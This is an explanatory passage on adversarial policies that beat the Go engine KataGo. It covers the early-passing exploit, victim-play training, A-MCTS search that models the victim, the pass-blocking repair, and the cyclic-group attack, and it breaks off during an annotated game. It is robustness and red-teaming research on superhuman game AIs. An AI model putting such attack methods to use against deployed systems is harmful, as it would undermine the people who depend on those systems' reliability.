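# How adversarial search found exploitable blind spots in superhuman Go programs

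## Superhuman Go programs and what was believed about their weaknesses before 2022

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. Computers took longer to beat the best humans at Go than at chess. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, and within about two years the best programs played better than any human. Players now study with these programs, called engines. The strongest engine that anybody can download is KataGo, which the programmer David Wu first released in 2019.

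In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reported training far weaker programs solely to beat KataGo, which they did in almost every game. One of these programs exposed a consistent error in how KataGo judges groups of stones that form a loop, and a strong amateur learned from its game records to exploit the error without computer assistance. The result came as a surprise, and it bears on whether people can find the errors of a system that outperforms them, and with what tools.

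### The game

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid. Once placed, stones don't move. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty intersections directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes all its stones off the board. A group with only one liberty is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

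An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A stone placed inside an eye usually has no liberties, so the opponent may play there only if the move immediately captures something. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group dead if it can neither make two eyes nor escape. When two enemy groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes, they race to capture each other. The side with more liberties usually wins, so miscounting the liberties of a large group can decide the game.

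In some positions, the players could retake a single stone from each other forever. The ko rule prevents this by forbidding a player from immediately retaking a stone if that would restore the previous position. Superko is stricter and forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo handles both rules. Its guide to openings on the small board, *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, pairs the simple ko rule with Japanese-style rules and superko with the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short formal rule set for computers.

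A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty points that only their stones surround. White also receives komi, typically 6.5 or 7.5 points, because Black moves first; the half point rules out a tie. At the end of a game between humans, the players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules skip this step and count every stone on the board, so one stray enemy stone can stop an otherwise safe territory from counting. Wang and colleagues used a komi of 6.5 and changed these rules slightly so that the scorer first removes enemy stones from areas enclosed by provably uncapturable groups. KataGo trained on many rule sets, most often this one, and its network receives the rule set as an input.

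When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with several handicap stones on the board. Wang and colleagues judge that a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine. Amateur ranks run from the high kyu grades of beginners down to 1 kyu, then up through the dan grades from 1 dan. One amateur rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9, with much smaller differences in strength between ranks.

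### How an AlphaZero-style engine chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi without using human games. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each legal move, with higher probabilities for moves that look promising. The value estimates the chance of winning from that position. Researchers often speak of a policy network and a value network, although in KataGo both share most of their layers.

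A Go program can play a move that the policy output favours without searching, but it plays better with a tree search. The program repeatedly follows a path through a tree of possible continuations, starting each time from the current position. At each step it prefers moves that have led to high values so far, with a bonus for moves that the policy output favours and the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program averages the new value into every position along the path. The number of visits is the number of positions examined this way before a move, and one visit means no search. When the search budget runs out, the program generally plays the move with the most visits.

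The search uses the same network for the opponent's turns, so the engine plans against a player much like itself. The network also supplies all the values at the ends of the search tree, so search corrects a mistaken evaluation only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly.

The network learns from self-play, in which the engine plays complete games against itself and uses search on every move. Training adjusts the policy output to imitate the moves the search settled on, and the value output to predict who won. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search produces better games to learn from. KataGo adds training targets, such as which player will own each point at the end, and some hand-designed inputs. Together these let it learn with far less computation than its predecessors. It caught up with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's re-creation of AlphaZero,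 after about 513 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. *Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 post by KataGo's developer on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, puts this at about a fiftieth of the computation that ELF needed.

KataGo's training has continued since then, using volunteers' machines from 2020 onwards, and another very strong network was announced on the project's training site in April 2026. Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest network available in late 2022. Its training had taken about 57 million self-play games and at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days, or more than 43 years on a single GPU.

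### How strong KataGo is

Go players rate strength on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points predicts about ten wins for every loss. In 2022 the top human professional had a rating of 3845 on the website goratings.org. Wang and colleagues placed the late-2022 network on this scale through a chain of intermediate opponents.

The chain of rating comparisons starts from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 using 80,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which gives it a rating of 4245 or more. The 20 wins are weak evidence for this assumption, because the 95% lower bound on the win rate is 83% and two of the four professionals ranked only 23rd and 30th. A later ELF network was about 150 points stronger, which gives a rating of 4395, and the best network from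 the original KataGo paper was about as strong as that one.

Without search, the late-2022 network won 27 of 3,200 games against that older KataGo network playing with 1,600 visits, which implies a gap of about 823 rating points. The older network would gain about 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, if ratings keep rising steadily with search that far. Subtracting both figures from 4395, the older network's rating at 80,000 visits, gives the late-2022 network a rating of about 2738 without search, the level of a weak professional.

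Search quickly makes the network stronger. With 8 playouts per move, its estimated rating is 3063, which would place it in the world's top 500. (A playout is one walk down the search tree, so the number of playouts is close to the number of visits.) The network passes the best human somewhere above 128 playouts, and at 512 its rating reaches about 4500, more than 600 points above the top-rated human.

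Rankings on the online server KGS support a similar estimate of the network's strength without search. Slightly weaker KataGo networks playing without search ranked 31st to 35th there, among people who rank in the top 100 in Europe. Wang and colleagues treat this ranking with caution because people concentrate less online than in tournaments and some of them cheat. They also note that a human can play the same bot repeatedly and adapt to its habits, while the bot does not change.

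These calculations assume transitivity, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C by the sum of the two gaps. Wang and colleagues call this assumption critical. KataGo's training notes include a similar warning about its own ratings, which come mostly from matches between networks of the same training run. The developer picked a varied pool of opponents to avoid "rock-paper-scissors" effects, but still expected the ratings to carry over only roughly to other engines. Even if the estimate were wrong by several hundred points, KataGo with a few thousand visits would still be ahead of every human. It is superhuman in the sense that it beats the best people in ordinary games, though some players later disputed the word. Its rating is an average over opponents who are trying to play good Go, so it doesn't measure how KataGo would do against the most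 dangerous opponent it could meet.

### Why cheap exploits seemed unlikely

It was accepted that KataGo had weaknesses, since Go has about 10^172 possible positions and perfect play is out of reach. The open question was how hard they would be to find. Self-play gives an engine millions of chances to find a way to beat itself, and once it does, training removes the weakness. By this reasoning, the exploits that remain should be hard to find. Go is also adversarial, so average results ought to predict the worst case better than they do in, say, image recognition, where ordinary training includes no opponent. Enthusiasts and professionals had also practiced against KataGo since 2019 without anyone reporting a reliable way to beat it. Wang and colleagues chose it as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

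In game theory, the exploitability of a fixed player π is how much the best possible opponent gains against it, compared with perfect play. Let f(σ, π) be the average result of strategy σ against π, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, with each side playing each colour equally often. Perfect play against perfect play then averages 0, so the exploitability of π is the largest value of f(σ, π) over all possible opponents σ. Nobody can compute this for a Go engine, but any opponent that beats the engine sets a lower bound. If a program wins 90% of its games against an engine, the engine's exploitability is at least 0.8.

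In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has exploitability 1, since paper wins every time. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time has exploitability 0, because no opponent can do better than break even. A pair of such strategies is called a Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues trace fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play, to a 1951 paper by G. W. Brown. Each new strategy in fictitious play is the best reply to the average of all earlier strategies, and in theory that average converges to an equilibrium over time.

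Real engines do something looser. They play against a current or recent version of themselves and improve by small, imperfect steps. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that starts with rock and learns only to beat its latest version will switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the last, but none is any harder to exploit. This happens because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), David Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, which can be false in a non-transitive game. Ranking strategies by strength also depends on transitivity, as *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

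*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argued that high-level Go does not resemble rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one and loses to another. The paper describes the strategies of a game as a spinning top, with height standing for skill and width for the amount of this non-transitivity at each level of skill. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to everyone, wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow again towards perfect play.

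*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) hypothesizes that games contain cycles of strategies, each of which beats the next, and that these cycles are long at middling skill but shrink among the strongest players. It supports the first part with a proof that full-size Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The construction is artificial. Each player uses its own half of the board to spell out an identity number of about 1,000 bits, reads the other's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table fixed in advance. The evidence for the second part is experimental. The experiments used about 1,000 players per game, mostly created by varying how far ahead a search program looks, and the cycles did shrink among the strongest. A year later, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) listed Go among the games for which tests had verified the hypothesis.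 If it holds, self-play may go in circles early in training, but should have stopped doing so by the time a player is as strong as KataGo.

The evidence was weaker than this summary suggests. Czarnecki and colleagues tested Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, far smaller than the standard 19×19, and used plain search programs instead of trained networks. Their theory also has a gap that would later matter. In its simplest version, strategies fall into layers, and every member of a higher layer beats every member of a lower one. Real games don't divide this neatly, so for those they group strategies into clusters and prove only that a higher cluster, played as the right mixture of its members, does at least as well as a lower one. An individual strategy in a low cluster may still beat one in a high cluster, so the theorem doesn't rule out a program that beats a champion but loses to beginners.

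Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training may produce agents that meet their training goal but remain highly exploitable, citing the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. They suggest that algorithms may suffer more from non-transitivity than people do. Wang and colleagues later spelled out what the hypothesis would imply for an engine like KataGo.

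### The weaknesses that players already knew

People who worked with Go engines had been collecting the engines' mistakes for years. The best known involves the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. The attacker puts a group in atari (one move from capture), the defender extends it by one stone, and the attacker puts it in atari again. This repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. The group dies if it runs into the edge or the attacker's stones, but if it meets a friendly stone, it escapes and the attacker's position usually collapses. Even a novice can predict the outcome by following the diagonal.

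Engines found ladders hard because the outcome depends on a stone at the far side of the board and on a long line of forced moves. ELF OpenGo often got them wrong, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) examined two Go networks for traces of the concepts that human commentators use, and ladders were by far the hardest to detect of the four board patterns it tested. More search reduces the errors, but Wang and colleagues report that they persist even with thousands of playouts per move. KataGo uses separate, ordinary code to read out ladders and gives the result to the network as an input.

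Engines also sometimes missed that they could capture a very large group, or were about to lose one, on the next move. They did this in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate human would have judged correctly. The developer also added code for this problem, which gives KataGo's network the liberty counts so that it does not have to compute them.

The Flying Dagger, a corner opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, needed a different fix. Some of its variations are extremely complicated, and a player who misses one strange-looking move falls behind. An engine that rarely enters these lines in self-play has little chance to learn them. In 2020 the developer therefore began a share of the self-play games from positions supplied from outside, some of them with a "hint", a good but unexpected move that the search then had to examine. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*,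 the note released with the new networks, says that they might be slightly weaker than their predecessors in matches among KataGo networks, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom arise there. Fixing a weakness could therefore look like a small loss of strength by the usual measure of progress. Researchers later trained a network of another design without those positions. When the professional Ryan Li opened with the Flying Dagger against it, the old weakness seemed to be back, according to the commentary on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website of the attack on KataGo.

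Mirror Go is an old trick in which one player copies the other's every move on the opposite side of the board. The copied player has to find a move that works for only one side, usually near the centre. In *Mirror Go as white*, a thread on a Go forum, a player who had tried the trick on KataGo reported that the engine, as Black, tends to build a huge capturing race and then take the centre point, which connects its own stones and breaks the symmetry. KataGo's developer replied that the program has special logic for mirror Go, which adjusts its choice of moves slightly in ordinary cases and more strongly in hard ones. This logic is off by default for analysis because it distorts the estimated chances of winning.

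None of these gave people a repeatable way to beat an engine that searches deeply. Mirror Go, for example, wins only when no generally good move happens to break the symmetry during the whole game. For most of the repairs, somebody noticed a pattern and the developer wrote code or added positions to handle it. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach cannot work for a flaw nobody has noticed.

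KataGo's developer had seen signs of a wider problem by 2019. A Jane Street post from that year lists large-scale fights and blind spots for certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of engines that were "otherwise superhuman". Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, involves both. Many consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed, and as far as the developer knew, every earlier engine had failed at it almost completely. He trained KataGo for a week on 28 processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games to maintain its general skill. By the end, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising moves that human analysts had found, and it proposed three new ones that turned a narrow win for Black into a narrow win for White.

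So an engine of this type could learn such positions if someone included them in its training. In a footnote, the developer suspected that deep reinforcement learning generally produces models that are not robust and explores some strategies too little. He saw similar failings in OpenAI Five and in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. He left for future work the question of whether there was a more general cure than training on one problem at a time.

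## The first attack: training a program to beat one fixed opponent, 2020 to November 2022

A computer can help find flaws that nobody has noticed. If a player's behaviour never changes, a program can learn to beat it by trial and error, and the style of play the program ends up with will point to a weakness in the player. In November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* that they had done this to KataGo. (They retitled the paper the next year, after finding a stronger attack.) Their method came from two earlier projects, one on simulated robots and the other on a copy of AlphaZero.

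### Simulated robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

Image classifiers make absurd mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors, often by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Programs that learn from rewards by trial and error (reinforcement learning) fail in the same way if an attacker alters their inputs. In practice, attackers can seldom do that. For example, a pedestrian can't edit the picture from a self-driving car's camera, but can choose where to stand. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an opponent could cause the same kind of error through its behaviour alone.

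Gleave and colleagues attacked existing players of two-player games between simulated robots, such as sumo wrestling and a penalty shoot-out. These players had trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The researchers froze one player, the victim, and trained a new opponent, the adversary, against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It could observe the victim's actions without limit but had no access to the weights, the learned numbers inside the victim's network.

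Freezing the victim simplifies the mathematics. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b. If the victim always draws b from the same probabilities π(b | s), the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. The adversary then faces a single-player problem, which standard learning methods can handle. A fixed victim is also realistic, because the makers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

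In one of the games, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% of the time by lying contorted on the ground and never standing up.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The masked runner beat the adversary in 99% of games. Against the ordinary blocker, masking raised the runner's loss rate from 47% to 78%. So the adversary was winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner saw, rather than by physically getting in its way. The results also formed a circle, which shouldn't happen in a game of skill: the adversary beat the normal runner, the normal runner did better than the masked one against the ordinary blocker, and the masked runner beat the adversary.

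Odd behaviour alone didn't produce this effect. Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games in sumo and in the running game, though they won 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs. The attack also didn't always work. In sumo between humanoid robots, where falling over loses the game, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

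Training the victim further against the adversary protected it from that adversary. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found another adversary that beat it, this time by physically interfering with it. People who tried to defend KataGo later had the same problem.

The robots were well below human level at these games, and perhaps that was the only reason they were fragile. Wang and colleagues chose Go to test that explanation.

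### Approximate best response in chess and Go

A team largely from DeepMind had already tried a similar attack on Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) proposed estimating a fixed player's exploitability in games as large as Go by training an opponent against it. The opponent's results give a lower bound on the player's exploitability. Their method, approximate best response, combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does, but the search uses the target's own policy to predict the target's moves.

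They first checked the method on two small games, Liar's Dice and a miniature form of poker, where a computer can calculate exactly how exploitable a program is. The trained opponents achieved between 86% and nearly 100% of that figure. They also argued that the effort needed to train such an opponent is informative. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable by the formal definition, since a perfect opponent beats both every time, but learning to beat the strong one is much harder.

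The method did much worse in chess than in Go. It beat a chess network that had trained for 50,000 steps but failed against versions trained for 100,000 steps or more. Great strength doesn't explain the failure, because even the fully trained chess network was no better than the standard engine Stockfish at a middling setting. Timbers and colleagues suspected that the attacking program never won a game by accident and so had nothing to learn from. They suggested starting from a network that already had some knowledge of games between such players.

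In Go, their opponent learned to beat the target however much the target searched, although it took longer to find the exploit when the target searched more. The target was a respectable player that beat two older Go programs every time without using search. The opponent exploited how the target handled the end of the game, steering play towards an almost full board on which the target's network predicted a certain win. Both players then passed, and the target lost under computer scoring. Timbers and colleagues note that human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for the target.

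The researchers explain why search didn't prevent the error. The target's policy output gave passing such a low probability that the search didn't examine it until the very end. The value output then wrongly rated the position after a pass as a certain win, so the search spent most of its visits there. In one game, the search eventually lowered the estimate to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that the engine chose it anyway.

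A 2022 revision of this work used a different copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the trained opponent won 90% of its games against this copy when the copy did not search, and 65% when it used 800 visits per move. The victim's strength is uncertain because it never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate its rating through chains of intermediate programs. They got 3174 starting from GNU Go, an old and weak program, and 3419 or 3813 starting from the stronger program Pachi, depending on how much Pachi searched. A comparison through earlier versions of AlphaGo put the victim slightly above Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo four games to one. The top human rating at the time was 3845. By these estimates, the victim was somewhere between the world's top 300 and slightly superhuman.

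The 2022 paper therefore has a weaker claim to novelty than its title suggests. Wang and colleagues say that their method was no major conceptual breakthrough and that the results are striking partly because the attack is so simple. Their contributions were a target whose strength other people could check and a better way to get the learning started.

### The threat model and victim-play

The project grew out of a single hand-composed board position that KataGo misplayed. Such a position may never come up in a real game, because the engine might not let an opponent reach it. Wang and colleagues therefore took on the harder task of beating KataGo from an empty board, using an adversary that could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

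The attacker's one advantage was gray-box access, which meant it could run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but could not read the network's weights. Anybody with a copy of a Go program has this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so the attack could have used them, but doing without them made the result relevant to commercial programs as well.

The attackers also had to decide what would count as success. Training KataGo for longer would eventually produce a program that beats the old version, but that would show only that KataGo could still improve. So they tracked the adversary's training time as well as its win rate. They also looked for a third player that loses to the victim but beats the adversary, because an adversary that beat the victim simply by playing better Go wouldn't lose to that player.

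Training followed KataGo's own procedure with one main change, called victim-play. The adversary played the frozen victim instead of itself and learned only from positions on its own turns. Learning from the victim's turns as well would have taught it to imitate the victim.

The adversary's network was much smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 40 in the strongest victim. Wang and colleagues found that evaluating one position takes about 700 million arithmetic operations with the small network and 33 billion with the large one, nearly 50 times as many. The adversary examined 600 positions before each move.

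The adversary started with random weights because the threat model ruled out copying the victim's. Wang and colleagues also thought that starting from scratch would make the adversary more likely to explore unusual weaknesses instead of becoming a better Go player. But a random network loses almost every game against KataGo, and the same problem probably caused the earlier attack in chess to fail.

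KataGo's extra training targets helped a little because a network can learn something from them even in a lost game. The main remedy was a curriculum, a sequence of opponents from easier to harder. The opponents were checkpoints, saved copies of KataGo's network that its developers publish from throughout its training. The adversary started against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through, the strongest of KataGo's 20-block networks, and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half of its games. The curriculum had six stages and ended with the late-2022 network. None of these opponents used search. An attacker can extend such a curriculum by keeping the last network and giving it more and more visits, which became important in the next attack.

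### How the adversary predicts the victim's replies

The adversary also needed a different kind of tree search. In KataGo's ordinary search, when a walk through the tree reaches a position x where it is the searching player's turn, it goes on to the next position c with the highest score on this formula:

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value of all the positions examined so far from c onwards. P(c) is the probability that the policy output gives to the move leading to c. N(x) and N(c) are the numbers of positions in the tree from x onwards and from c onwards, and α is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Programmers call this rule PUCT.

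The second part of the formula is the bonus for likely but neglected moves. Suppose α is 1, N(x) is 101 and the policy output gives a move a probability of 0.1. The bonus is 1.0 if the search has never tried the move, and 0.1 once the tree holds nine positions beyond it. After that, further visits depend mainly on the move's average value. For an untried move, KataGo sets V(c) to the current position's average value minus a small penalty.

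On the opponent's turns, ordinary search uses the same formula in reverse, still with the searcher's own network, to find the move that is worst for the searcher. In victim-play that would be a mistake, because the adversary is trying to exploit errors that only the victim makes.

Wang and colleagues replaced this part of the search and called the result adversarial Monte-Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS. Its basic version, A-MCTS-S, keeps the formula for the adversary's turns. When a walk reaches a position where the victim is to move, the search runs the victim's network and picks a move at random according to the probabilities in its policy output. A victim without search chooses its moves the same way, so the prediction is as good as it can be.

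A-MCTS-S also changes the averages to count only positions where the adversary is to move or the game has ended. A likely reason is that the adversary's network was trained only on the adversary's own turns, so its estimates for the victim's turns would be unreliable.

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the prediction makes. Suppose the adversary can choose between a sound move A, which gives it a 10% chance of winning, and a bait move B. After B, its chance of winning is 2% if the victim answers correctly and 95% if the victim answers wrongly. The victim's network gives the wrong answer 90% of the time.

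An ordinary search that finds the correct answer to B assumes the opponent will play it. It values B at about 0.02 and chooses A. A-MCTS-S draws the victim's reply from the victim's own network, so over many walks it values B at

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.857

and chooses B. The bait is in fact the better choice whenever the victim answers wrongly more than about 9% of the time. A strong human player would call B a bad move, and against anybody else it would be.

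The method goes wrong if the victim searches. Suppose that search reduces the victim's error rate to 5%. The true value of B is then about 0.067, which is lower than the value of A. A-MCTS-S still models the victim as its network without search, so it values B at 0.857 and chooses it, which leads to a lost position.

A-MCTS-R, the second version, avoids this by running the victim's full search each time a walk reaches one of the victim's turns. The computation required grows with the victim's search budget. If the adversary examines 200 positions, half of them the victim's turns, and the victim uses 64 visits, each move requires 100 × 64 + 100 = 6,500 network evaluations, compared with about 200 for A-MCTS-S. Wang and colleagues trained with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R mainly to see how much they could gain from predicting the victim's moves more accurately.

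### What the adversary learned

The trained adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the late-2022 network playing without search. The network's exploitability is therefore about 0.998 or higher, out of a maximum of 1. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games, less than 0.2% of the number KataGo had played, and 20.4 V100 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary takes a small territory in one corner and lets KataGo surround most of the rest of the board. It then scatters a few weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them and would then win by a wide margin. Instead it passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer rules, the adversary scores its corner, where there are no enemy stones. KataGo gets nothing for its large empty areas because the adversary's stones are still there. Wang and colleagues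 removed enemy stones from provably safe areas before scoring, but this doesn't help KataGo because it passes before its territory is provably safe.

In a sample of 250 games, the victim lost 247 after passing and won the other three. After its last move, its value output always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points, a lead large enough to make passing reasonable, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

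Near the end of these games, the predictions of the adversary's own small network were typically off by less than 2 points, while the victim's were off by more than 220. Neural networks can therefore learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network judged them so badly because nothing like them had come up in its self-play.

The strategy didn't work against people. One member of the team, who had little experience of Go and ranked himself below 20 kyu, played the adversary twice and won both games overwhelmingly. The test was flawed because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict his moves, but a better model of him probably wouldn't have helped, since he knew not to pass too early. So a near-beginner beat the adversary, the adversary beat KataGo, and KataGo without search plays like a weak professional. The attackers were looking for a circle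 of results like this, which many had expected to be rare at that level of skill.

The adversary also specialised in beating one victim. Towards the end of training, its win rate against the older checkpoint from the start of the curriculum fell to about 22%, even though that network was weaker than the newer one. A second adversary, trained against the older checkpoint, did better against that checkpoint than against the newer network. Each stage of KataGo's training seems to have had some weaknesses of its own.

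To see how simple an attack could be, Wang and colleagues wrote several basic programs by hand, after watching the trained adversary, and tried them on the same victims. One played random moves along the outermost free edge of the board, another filled the board in a spiral, a third played anywhere at random, and a fourth copied the opponent's moves in mirror image. The edge program did best, winning 45% of its games as White against the late-2022 network without search. Their wins usually came from komi, so the programs hardly ever won as Black. The trained adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points.

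The older checkpoint did much worse. Without search, it lost every game to both the edge program and the program that moved at random. These programs were simple to write, but nobody seems to have thought of trying them on an engine that strong. With 4 or more visits, both networks became much harder to beat this way.

A small amount of search by the victim also stopped the trained adversary. When the victim used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate dropped from 100% to 15.3%, and letting the adversary search more didn't help. Predicting the victim's search with A-MCTS-R raised the win rate to 87.8%, but it fell to 8% when the victim used 16 visits. With 32 visits or more, the victim was safe from this adversary.

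The first version of the paper reported much better results against search, with an 80% win rate at 32 visits and 54% at 64 visits when the adversary examined 4,096 positions. It rated KataGo with 64 visits among the world's top 20 players and described the attack as working against near-superhuman play. The 2023 version gives the lower figures for this attack. According to these, the pass attack defeats a network of professional strength but stops working well below the settings at which KataGo is superhuman.

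### Was it only a technicality?

Many Go players were unimpressed. In a game between people, the two sides would have agreed that the adversary's scattered stones were dead, taken them off the board and given KataGo the win. By this argument, the adversary had exploited a difference between how people finish a game and how a computer scores one, without outplaying KataGo. KataGo had merely passed when any sensible player would. Timbers and colleagues had given the same caveat about their own result.

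Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under the rules it was trained on and configured to use. KataGo has an optional setting for games with people that makes it more willing to pass once the result looks clear, but that setting was off in all their training and test games.

The setting does affect how easy the trick is. The same inexperienced team member tried to copy the adversary's style by hand and failed against KataGo in the standard configuration. He then tried it on the online server KGS against a KataGo bot ranked 8 dan, with the friendlier setting switched on, and won by 18.5 points. Against the standard configuration, the trained adversary must have been doing something more precise than he could learn from its games.

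The reply is convincing about fairness. KataGo was given the rules and was free to go on capturing stones, and its value output is meant to predict the result under those rules. But the critics were right that the exploit revealed little about KataGo's understanding of Go. KataGo rated the scattered stones as weak and could have captured them. Its mistake was to pass when it still needed to capture them. If the pass attack had been the only result, it would have been fair to call it a quirk in how a network without search ends its games.

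### Blocking the exploit, and what that made possible

To confirm that passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that prevented the victim from passing too early. The rule relies on pass-alive groups, which the opponent couldn't capture even if their owner passed on every turn. KataGo's code already included an algorithm, published by David Benson in 1976, that identifies these groups. The victim may pass only if it has no legal moves or if all its legal moves are inside territory surrounded by its own pass-alive groups. The program enforces this after the search by setting the probability of passing to zero whenever the rule forbids it.

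The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games against the late-2022 network, which played without search. The hand-written programs also lost, except for occasional wins by the one that used mirror play.

The repair lengthened games against the adversary from an average of 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game, because the victim had to keep playing long after the result was clear. Human opponents would find that maddening. The repair also depended on exact knowledge about Go that people happened to have. For a system in another field, there may be no algorithm for determining when it is safe to stop.

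The rule also created a weakness that KataGo didn't have before. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever player fills one of them lets their opponent capture. If no useful move remains elsewhere on the board, a player should pass, but the new rule often forbids it.

Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another adversary against the repaired victim. This adversary started from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and it learned to set up a seki and wait. In one example, the ordinary KataGo network with 128 visits passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points. The repaired version has to move, so it plays into the seki and loses its stones there, and White wins by 25.5 points. This adversary lost to KataGo without the repair.

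Still, the repair helped the attackers more than it helped KataGo. Training on wins and losses keeps reinforcing a trick that wins nearly every game, so as long as early passing worked, the adversary would keep returning to it and miss any deeper flaw. With that trick blocked, the adversary could win only by finding a different flaw.

So Wang and colleagues ran the attack again on victims with the passing rule switched on. They made the early stages of the curriculum much easier, starting with a 6-block KataGo network from near the start of its training. Eleven stages led up to the late-2022 network without search. After that the network stayed the same while its search budget grew from 2 visits to 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072 at the 28th stage. Once the victim began to search, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance, up from 50%. This time the adversary learned to capture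 large groups of stones that KataGo's network rated as safe.

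## The cyclic attack, January to July 2023

The new adversary captured groups whose stones formed a closed loop around some of the adversary's stones. Such cyclic groups rarely come up in ordinary games, and Wang and colleagues did not know that Go engines misjudge them until training produced an adversary that exploited the error. They added the attack to their paper in January 2023, then trained the adversary for longer and published fuller tests in later versions, up to July.

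The attack is a race to capture. The adversary places a few stones where KataGo can easily surround them. KataGo surrounds them, and its stones join into a loop. The stones inside look dead, which makes the loop look safe, because KataGo could capture them and gain room for eyes. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounds the loop from the outside. If the loop runs out of liberties before KataGo has captured anything important, the adversary captures the whole loop and the stones inside survive.

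### An annotated game

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player and the team's Go expert, annotated a typical game for FAR AI's *Game analysis*, a page on the project's website. (FAR AI is a research organisation where several of the team worked.) KataGo played Black with the rule against early passing switched on, and examined 1,600 positions per move, enough to make it superhuman. The adversary played White and examined 600 positions per move.

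White's opening moves were poor. By move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine thought a strong human player would also have had a large advantage from there.

At move 20 White began to build a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Pelrine saw the adversary do this consistently. It placed most of its other stones on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. He suspected this helped White later. A player who is already strong in an area can safely ignore several enemy moves there, so White could add stones around Black's position without drawing a direct reply.

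From move 74, White began using its four "dead" stones to help encircle Black's stones in the top left. The encirclement took more than 100 moves, and by the end Black's stones there formed an isolated group that looped round and connected to itself. The whole attack was visible on the board, and KataGo had nearly 60 turns in which to respond.

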